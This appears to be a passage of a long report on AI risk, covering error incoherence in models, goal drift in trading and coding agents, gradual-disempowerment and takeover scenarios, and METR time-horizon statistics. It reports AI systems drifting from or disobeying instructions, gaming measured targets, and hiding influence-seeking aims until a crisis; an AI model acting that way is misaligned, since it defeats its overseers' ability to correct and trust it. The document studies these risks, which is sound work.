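Barak and Edelman expect an AI's long plans to fail, while Soares and the AI Futures Project expect sufficiently capable agents to carry them out. Both sides mainly consider harm that a human or machine is trying to cause. Other researchers worry about harms that nobody plans. An AI system in charge of something dangerous could make a mistake at a bad moment, or many AI systems could gradually take over the work through which people now influence companies and governments. Because neither harm requires a successful plan, the tendency of long plans to fail would do little to prevent it.

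Accidents become more common as success falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies give AI agents 100 million long tasks a year, the agents fail at 10% of them, and one failure in a million does serious harm. There would be ten serious accidents a year. If the tasks became twice as long and the hazard rate stayed the same, the agents would fail at 19% of them and there would be nineteen serious accidents. By contrast, an attacker whose plan becomes twice as long is less likely to do any harm.

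### Erratic errors and consistent ones

In an essay on the "hot mess theory" of AI misalignment, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal in everything it does. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine themselves and change their minds about what they want. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was. The evidence is thin because it consists of eleven people's impressions.

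He then helped to turn the idea into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has bias, and one that gives a different reading each time has variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

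For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test in one run out of ten, the error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 10%. If it passes in nine runs out of ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 90%.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the software problems in SWE-bench, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On that question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable.

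On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the result. Another possible explanation is that, for some questions, a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering.

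The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small neural networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

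Averaging ten answers to the same question cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it usually can't undo an action and try again from the same point.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. On their blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a goal its developers trained into it by mistake, so they want relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by exploiting flaws in how people measure its work.

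The LessWrong user RobertM objected, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that this measure has little to do with how dangerous an AI is. An AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it would hardly ever make a mistake. The programming example has the same problem, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test always equals the pass rate, so a model can become more "incoherent" simply by improving. RobertM also thought that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models', but did not dispute the finding about length.

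Sohl-Dickstein replied that an AI with mostly erratic errors would still be preferable, because any unwanted goals would differ between copies and change over time. He added that a secretly scheming AI would show up as bias. That is true if the AI acts on its goal during the tests, but an AI that behaved perfectly until it had an opportunity would make no errors to measure. He stood by the paper but apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post, which the team then revised.

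A system with high variance can also be powerful. A participant in a discussion of the original essay, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, observed that people sabotage themselves all the time and still control what happens to gorillas. Long runs can also be consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs by four models on 50 programming tasks. Claude behaved most consistently and Llama least, even though Llama's runs were shorter. On an initial set of ten tasks, Claude solved 58% and Llama 4%.

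The finding about length also does not explain what goes wrong during a long run. A LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read earlier from one that never looks for information it needs and one that understands the situation but chooses badly. The author predicts that the first failure causes most of the measured incoherence. To test this, researchers could repeat the relevant information just before the agent decides and see whether the error disappears.

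### Agents that drift from their instructions

An agent that loses track of its instructions might act at random, or it might steadily pursue a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. They told AI agents that the fund's real goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but that they should first maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agents then had to notice when the fund had reached that size, sell their polluting shares and buy cleaner ones.

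Agents drifted more the longer they had spent pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents failed more often by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. When Arike and colleagues replaced the trading history with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. The drift therefore seems to come less from the distance from the original instructions than from the agent's tendency to repeat what it has been doing.

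Newer models do better, but several still drift when they take over from a model that has already drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profits and sent them messages urging them to focus on emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from the goal, several continued in the same direction. In the version where the goal changes partway through, many identified the right goal and spent new money correctly but never sold the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in all of the fund experiments. Most models recovered more easily in a simulated hospital queue, where they had fewer choices to make.

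Drift can also be stronger in one direction than another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated security check to save time, it obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was disobeying in all ten runs. It showed little drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Many people would approve of an agent that insists on security, but the result also means that anyone able to edit the comments could exploit the agent's values to make it disobey its instructions.

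In these experiments, failing agents often stick to a wrong course. Hägele and colleagues would count an error that recurs in every run as bias. Chen and colleagues define coherence as keeping to one evolving goal and plan within a run, so an agent that always drifts in the same way is incoherent by their definition but consistent by Hägele and colleagues' definition. The experiments used small, artificial settings, and the models are no longer the best available, but newer agents showed a related weakness in *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game. Most eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, but they tended to forget small steps when nothing alerted them to the omission.

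Goal drift is also hard to tell apart from good judgement. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new information may be doing what Soares expects of a capable planner. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift.

The difference between erratic and consistent errors matters most when many agents act. If 10,000 agents each push something one unit off course in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 100 units. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 10,000 units. Erratic errors can still cause a disaster at a single nuclear plant, but a disaster for a whole society more plausibly requires errors that many systems share, or an accident that spreads.

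### Harm from many systems at once

Christiano, the alignment researcher who questioned Barak and Edelman's argument, doubts that a catastrophe will begin with one powerful AI taking its makers by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two other possibilities. The first arises because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to reduce crime, and easier to train it to raise profits than to serve customers well. A weak AI may have to do the real job to improve the figure, but a stronger one can find other ways, such as discouraging people from reporting crimes.

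At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy becomes harder to understand, they need AI's help to do this too, and they judge that help by another measure. Eventually their decisions have little effect on what happens, although they still hold public office and own shares.

Suppose a regulator shuts down the company whose AI manipulates customers the most. Its rivals also train their AI to raise profits, so they take over its customers and in time discover the same methods. A country could hold back, but Christiano expects it to fall behind other countries economically and militarily. The harm comes from a way of training AI that nearly everyone uses, and it doesn't require any company to plan to disempower people.

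In Christiano's second scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training could favour them, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Screening would catch the clumsy ones and leave those that hide their aims better. Society comes to depend on many such systems. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster leads a few of them to stop cooperating, which makes the crisis worse and leads others to do the same. Switching off one system would achieve little, because the rest have had similar training and people rely on them too. This scenario is closer to the plotting AI that Barak and Edelman discuss, since the systems must behave well until the crisis. But they don't need a joint plan, and the outcome can still occur if many of them fail to gain influence.

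People may also become unable to take work back from AI. Christiano (AXRP, 2021) compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. Together, these employees would be much more powerful than humanity and could stop people from taking the work back, and people would have no other workforce to turn to.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on processes that resist interference in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whoever fills its roles, and survives the removal of some participants. His main example is a "production web" of automated companies. It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, including the chief executive's, and companies that refuse to use it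 lose business to those that do. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, at a speed and complexity that people can't follow. Their production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

If the board of one of these companies ordered it to slow down, competitors would take its market share. Replacing its AI with a perfectly obedient one would make little difference, because the board would still have to compete. Critch concluded that making each AI system serve its owner is not enough to keep people safe, because part of the danger comes from how the owners and their systems interact.

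Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended this reasoning beyond the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them running. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and often treat them worse. If AI can do most work more cheaply than people can, every government might end up in a similar position.

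The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that replaced their workers would have more money to spend on lobbying, and a government that drew its taxes mainly from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Culture that AI produces and spreads could make the new arrangements seem normal. Shutting down one AI developer wouldn't stop this, because others would sell the same services. If voters won a law to protect jobs, companies facing foreign competition would press for its repeal, and a government afraid of military rivals might agree. People as a whole could lose control in this way even if no AI sought power and every AI did what its users asked.

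### Whether people would stop it

A slow harm gives people time to notice it and respond. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. They have done much less about greenhouse gases, despite decades of warnings. Responding requires accurate information and the power to act on it. In Christiano's first scenario, people lose the information because AI systems are improving the figures that would reveal the problem. People lose the power in Kulveit's scenario, where a strike achieves nothing once employers no longer need the strikers. Neither argument shows that people would lose the information or the power before they had used it.

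Institutions might also adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep AI out of important jobs until it has proved itself in minor ones. Governments can go further and make laws that bind every company. Such a law might stop Critch's production web, which shutting down one company doesn't, just as pollution laws keep dirty factories from undercutting clean ones. Owners with trustworthy AI advisers would have good reason to support it, since the advisers could warn them where the competition was leading. The usual reply is that companies and countries compete across borders, so they would need an international agreement, reached while people still had enough influence to enforce it.

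These scenarios therefore depend on several conditions holding together: AI has to become cheaper than people at most work, competition has to remain intense, governments have to fail to cooperate, and the loss of influence has to become hard to reverse. If there were five such conditions, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Unlike the steps of a plan, though, these conditions don't need anyone to carry them out or keep them secret. If one company fails to replace its workers with AI, the next can still try. Estimates of the chances are mostly guesswork, because nobody has yet measured such a process in a whole society.

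An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks can be very profitable, and short trials may not reveal how it behaves in long ones. Some companies may therefore put erratic systems in charge of something dangerous, despite the objection to the accident scenario that they won't. Many will be careful, particularly after a first serious accident. Saebo and colleagues warn that checks at the start are not enough, because the agents in their experiments often began by following instructions and broke them later. The LessWrong post on the three kinds of failure adds that financial pressure leads people to adopt agents too early, and suggests that constant small failures could gradually weaken a society even without a large disaster.

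The same objection applies in a different way to gradual disempowerment. People won't hand over most of the economy to agents that keep failing at long tasks, so this danger grows as AI becomes more reliable. Accidents are most likely while agents are good enough for companies to use in important jobs but still fail fairly often. A society could have a period of accidents first, then slowly lose control once agents became dependable.

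## Does the risk of failure stay constant as AI tasks get longer?

All three views depend partly on how quickly an agent's success falls as its tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. If its hazard rate is constant, it will complete only one in sixteen of those that take forty hours. If the hazard rate falls as tasks lengthen, it might complete one in five, or even one in three. Most of the evidence on which is closer to the truth comes from METR's tests of AI agents.

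### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software. Ninety-seven tasks came from HCAST, which covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench and are machine-learning research problems that take people about eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take people 30 seconds or less, to measure the early models too.

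One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they could, and measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people had about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally worked from the same instructions as the agents and, like new employees, knew little about the task beforehand.

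The agents then attempted each task several times, and a computer program scored the results. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the chance that the agent completes it, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and each doubling of t reduces these odds by the same proportion. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

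The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. On a logistic curve, this gap means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it can't fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that doing better on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part that describes shorter tasks.

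### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that both kinds of horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a month of working time between late 2028 and early 2031.

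In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had done timed runs of only five of those 31, so METR used estimated times for the rest. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The measured pace of progress therefore depends to some extent on which tasks METR includes.

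Models soon became too good for this collection as well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence gives a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

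METR's November update added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update also included open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

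If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little under two years. Even then, agents would fail at half of the year-long tasks. Estimating how they would do on tasks much shorter or longer than their 50% horizon requires knowing how their success rate changes across all task lengths.

### Ord's half-life

Ord proposed the simplest possible shape in 2025. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

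S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T is then the agent's half-life, since each additional T of task length halves the chance of success. The same formula gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is about a third of T, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. Given the noise in the data, that is fairly close to the third that a constant risk of failure predicts. Ord also compared his curves with METR's results for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as logistic curves. His formula has one adjustable number instead of two, so he thought it was the better starting assumption. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks have many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier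 mistakes.

The results for people didn't fit the formula as well. The people METR tested completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the figures combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard. He called for a formal statistical test of both curves.

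### A hazard rate that falls with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton carried out such a test. He fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If k is less than 1, the hazard rate falls with length. At a k of 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

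Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k when the 50% horizon is ten hours.

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The 40-hour figure for k = 0.6 comes from dividing 40 by 10 to get 4, then raising 4 to the power 0.6 to get about 2.3. The chance of success is then 2^(−2.3), or about 20%.

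If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k completes more of the tasks longer than that horizon but fails at more of the shorter ones. The 99% horizon in this example is about 9 minutes if k is 1 and about 31 seconds if k is 0.6.

Ord accepted the result in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the original study also suggests that k is below 1, since it corresponds to a k of about 0.7.

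Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower at every length, while their k had hardly changed. This agrees with Lifland's impression that the curve had not yet flattened as agents improved. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its k was much like that of other agents, which puzzled him, though he noted that the data for any single model are noisy.

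### Comparing agents with people

An agent whose k is higher than people's can be more reliable than they are on short tasks but less reliable on long ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to calculate the task length at which agents and people are equally reliable. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

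Hamilton's figures help to explain how the crossing point could grow so much faster than the agent's 50% horizon. If k is 0.6 for the agent and 0.37 for people, doubling the agent's horizon makes the crossing point about six times as long. Barak and Edelman would then be right that an AI's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, at least for any one model on these tasks. But the length at which the advantage disappears would be growing very quickly, so agents would soon have an advantage on most tasks that people undertake.

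However, the human curve is a poor guide to what people can do when a project matters to them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's testers had an incentive to drop tasks when they were making no progress, and mostly had to stop after about eight hours. An employee would usually ask a colleague for help or come back the next day.

The formula also gives absurd results for people on very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of ten hours and a k of 0.37, a person's 99% horizon would be 0.4 seconds, which is too short to read the instructions. Some failures on short tasks probably come from carelessness, misunderstandings or faulty tests, which don't depend on task length. A Weibull curve fitted to the whole range of task lengths cannot separate these failures from the rest.

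### Very reliable agents and very long tasks

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard rate when the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is fivefold. The average hazard therefore falls under both the logistic and the Weibull curves, and the choice between them is about how the hazard behaves at the extremes. In Hamilton's tests, each curve fitted better for seven of the models, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data.

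The two curves are nearly the same for tasks on which an agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tests could also change the result, because an agent that fails one short task in a hundred may be unreliable, or that task may be impossible.

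For long plans, the other end of the curve matters at least as much. If a task were a hundred times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the agent would succeed about one time in 50 on a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the two horizons. On a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, it would succeed about one time in 60,000. If many agents tried the task independently, at least one would probably succeed at the first rate, but not at the second. No test has come close to settling which curve holds at this length, because the task would have to last 2,700 hours for the best current models.

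The shape also affects how soon very reliable agents will arrive. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach the 50% horizon's present length of 27 hours. If k is 0.6, it must double about ten times. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and k stays the same, agents will reach 99% success on tasks of that length in a little under two years with a constant hazard, and in about three years with a k of 0.6. A plotter who can tolerate many failures could act much earlier than one who needs near certainty.

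### Human time is not running time

In the hazard rate these studies use, t is the time a task takes a person, not the time an agent has been working. METR says agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go. It describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty rather than of how long an agent can work unattended.

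Hamilton's result therefore means that agents complete more of the 40-hour tasks than one would expect if the hazard were constant, given their success on 10-hour tasks. It doesn't mean that an agent is less likely to make a fatal mistake late in a run than early on, because the data record whether each run succeeded but not when a failed run went wrong. The curve of success against task length could look the same whether agents made most of their fatal mistakes in the first few minutes or just before the end.

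The results also don't apply directly to a plan made up of separate projects. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it tries to include only tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of two unrelated ten-hour tasks, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete both 25% of the time, even if its k is 0.6. The 35% in the table applies to a single twenty-hour task. A plan to found a company and then win an election may behave more like two unrelated tasks than one long one.

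### Safe and risky tasks

The falling hazard may also come from averaging over easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in 2025. If an agent had a constant hazard on every task, but a half-life of 40 hours on half of them and 2.5 hours on the rest, it would complete about 45% of all ten-hour tasks, 36% of twenty-hour tasks and 25% of forty-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the ten-hour figure with a single constant hazard would give about 20% for twenty-hour tasks and 4% for forty-hour tasks. The actual rates are higher because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the half with the 40-hour half-life.

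METR's tasks vary widely in how hard they are for an agent, even when they take people about the same time. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

So a k below 1 may show only that some long tasks suit agents, and it is not good evidence that they recover from their mistakes. Zhao's analysis showed that the same average curve could even come from tasks whose hazard rises during the work. An agent could benefit from the mixture of tasks if it can recognise the ones it is good at and choose its plans accordingly. An agent that has to carry out a particular plan would not have this advantage, and its real chance of success might be far above or below the average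 for tasks of that length.

### Does twice the time mean twice the difficulty?

Both METR's curve and the Weibull have a smooth shape that someone chose in advance. In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could bend. They used item-response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form, their formula is

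ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − β × difficulty of the task

where β is the same for every model. They treated a task's difficulty as the sum of a part that depends on how long it takes people, an effect shared by similar tasks, and an effect specific to that task. For the first part they used a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly together. They also allowed for the fact that repeated runs by one model at one task tend to end the same way, so that eight identical results did not count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

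Agents were barely more likely to fail as the time a person needs for a task rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but difficulty rose fairly steadily with length below and above that range. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. None of the simpler curves can reproduce this plateau, because in all of them success keeps falling as tasks get longer.

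The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement was for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth of time horizons, but they warned that the relationship between time and difficulty might not hold for tasks longer than those METR had tested, which went up to about 30 hours. The success rate might hardly fall between week-long and month-long tasks, or it might collapse.

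### How accurate are the human times?

All of these analyses also depend on the lengths METR assigned to its tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from only a few successful attempts or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

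Failed attempts are one source of systematic error, because if only the quickest people finish a task, the average of successful times will make it look shorter than it is for most professionals. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The choice of people to time can have a larger effect in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the code.

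An error that multiplies every task's measured length by the same factor changes T but not k, so it can't explain the falling hazard. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks can change both. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one such possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the longest tasks would take an average professional more time than METR recorded, and agents' success would fall more gently with length than any of the fitted curves suggest.

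## Do errors accumulate or get corrected when AI agents use tools?

METR's results don't show when failed runs go wrong or how many mistakes successful runs contain. Other researchers have studied this by following AI models step by step. Mistakes tend to accumulate when a model builds on its own earlier output and has no sign that the output is wrong. Models avoid or repair many mistakes when they reason before answering, or when software compares several attempts at the same step.

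### LeCun's argument

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is "autoregressive", meaning that it chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, including those it wrote itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that this makes an answer less likely to be correct the longer it gets. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with chance (1 − e)^n. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive.

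This is the product rule applied to words. At a 1% error rate per token, an answer would have only an even chance of being correct after about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. Models often write correct answers thousands of tokens long, so either the error rate is tiny or the rule does not describe them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the rule's assumptions of constant risk, independent errors and no repair. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. LeCun still told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

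A model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and replace it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer (*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*). The assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error is therefore the easiest to refute, yet *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds its theory on it. The assumption is reasonable for an email the agent has already sent, but not for a draft it can still edit.

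*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption of a constant error rate. It argues that a few "key tokens" carry most of the risk, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are safe. The answer is correct 82% of the time. An answer ten times as long would be correct 13% of the time if it had 200 key tokens, but 67% of the time if it had only 40. How fast the number of key tokens grows probably depends on the task. It may grow slowly in an essay if the writer settles the main points early, and faster in a long calculation, where any line can contain an error.

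### Training on one's own mistakes

Robotics researchers had studied the same problem more than ten years earlier in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

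One of their tests, a car-racing game, shows why. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the learner drifts to the edge, it has little to copy and may do the wrong thing at every remaining step. At each of T steps, it has probability ε of making its first mistake, which can lead to as many as T others. Multiplying T, ε and T gives up to about T²ε expected mistakes.

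If ε is 0.1% and every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, the learner averages about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. A learner that always recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert labels each situation the learner gets into with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the original recordings, retrain the learner on all of them, and repeat. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. This bound grows in proportion to T if an expert could get back on course within a few steps, because u is then small. If even an expert could not recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound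 grows with T² again.

Later work confirmed that the benefit of asking the expert for help depends on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, asking for help is no better than copying recordings. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a proof that DAgger does better when mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that some of DAgger's success in practice may have causes unrelated to task length.

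These results describe the total loss from mistakes. The chance of making no mistakes still falls as (1 − ε)^T, even for a learner that recovers every time. Linear growth in total loss is good news for driving, where a driver can wobble and still arrive, but it is much less useful to a plotter whose first mistake leads to an arrest.

Language models first learn by imitating text that people wrote, much like the learner who only has recordings. Reinforcement learning then trains them on their own attempts. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed this for language models in 2015, partly so that a model would learn to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them.

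### Adding up numbers

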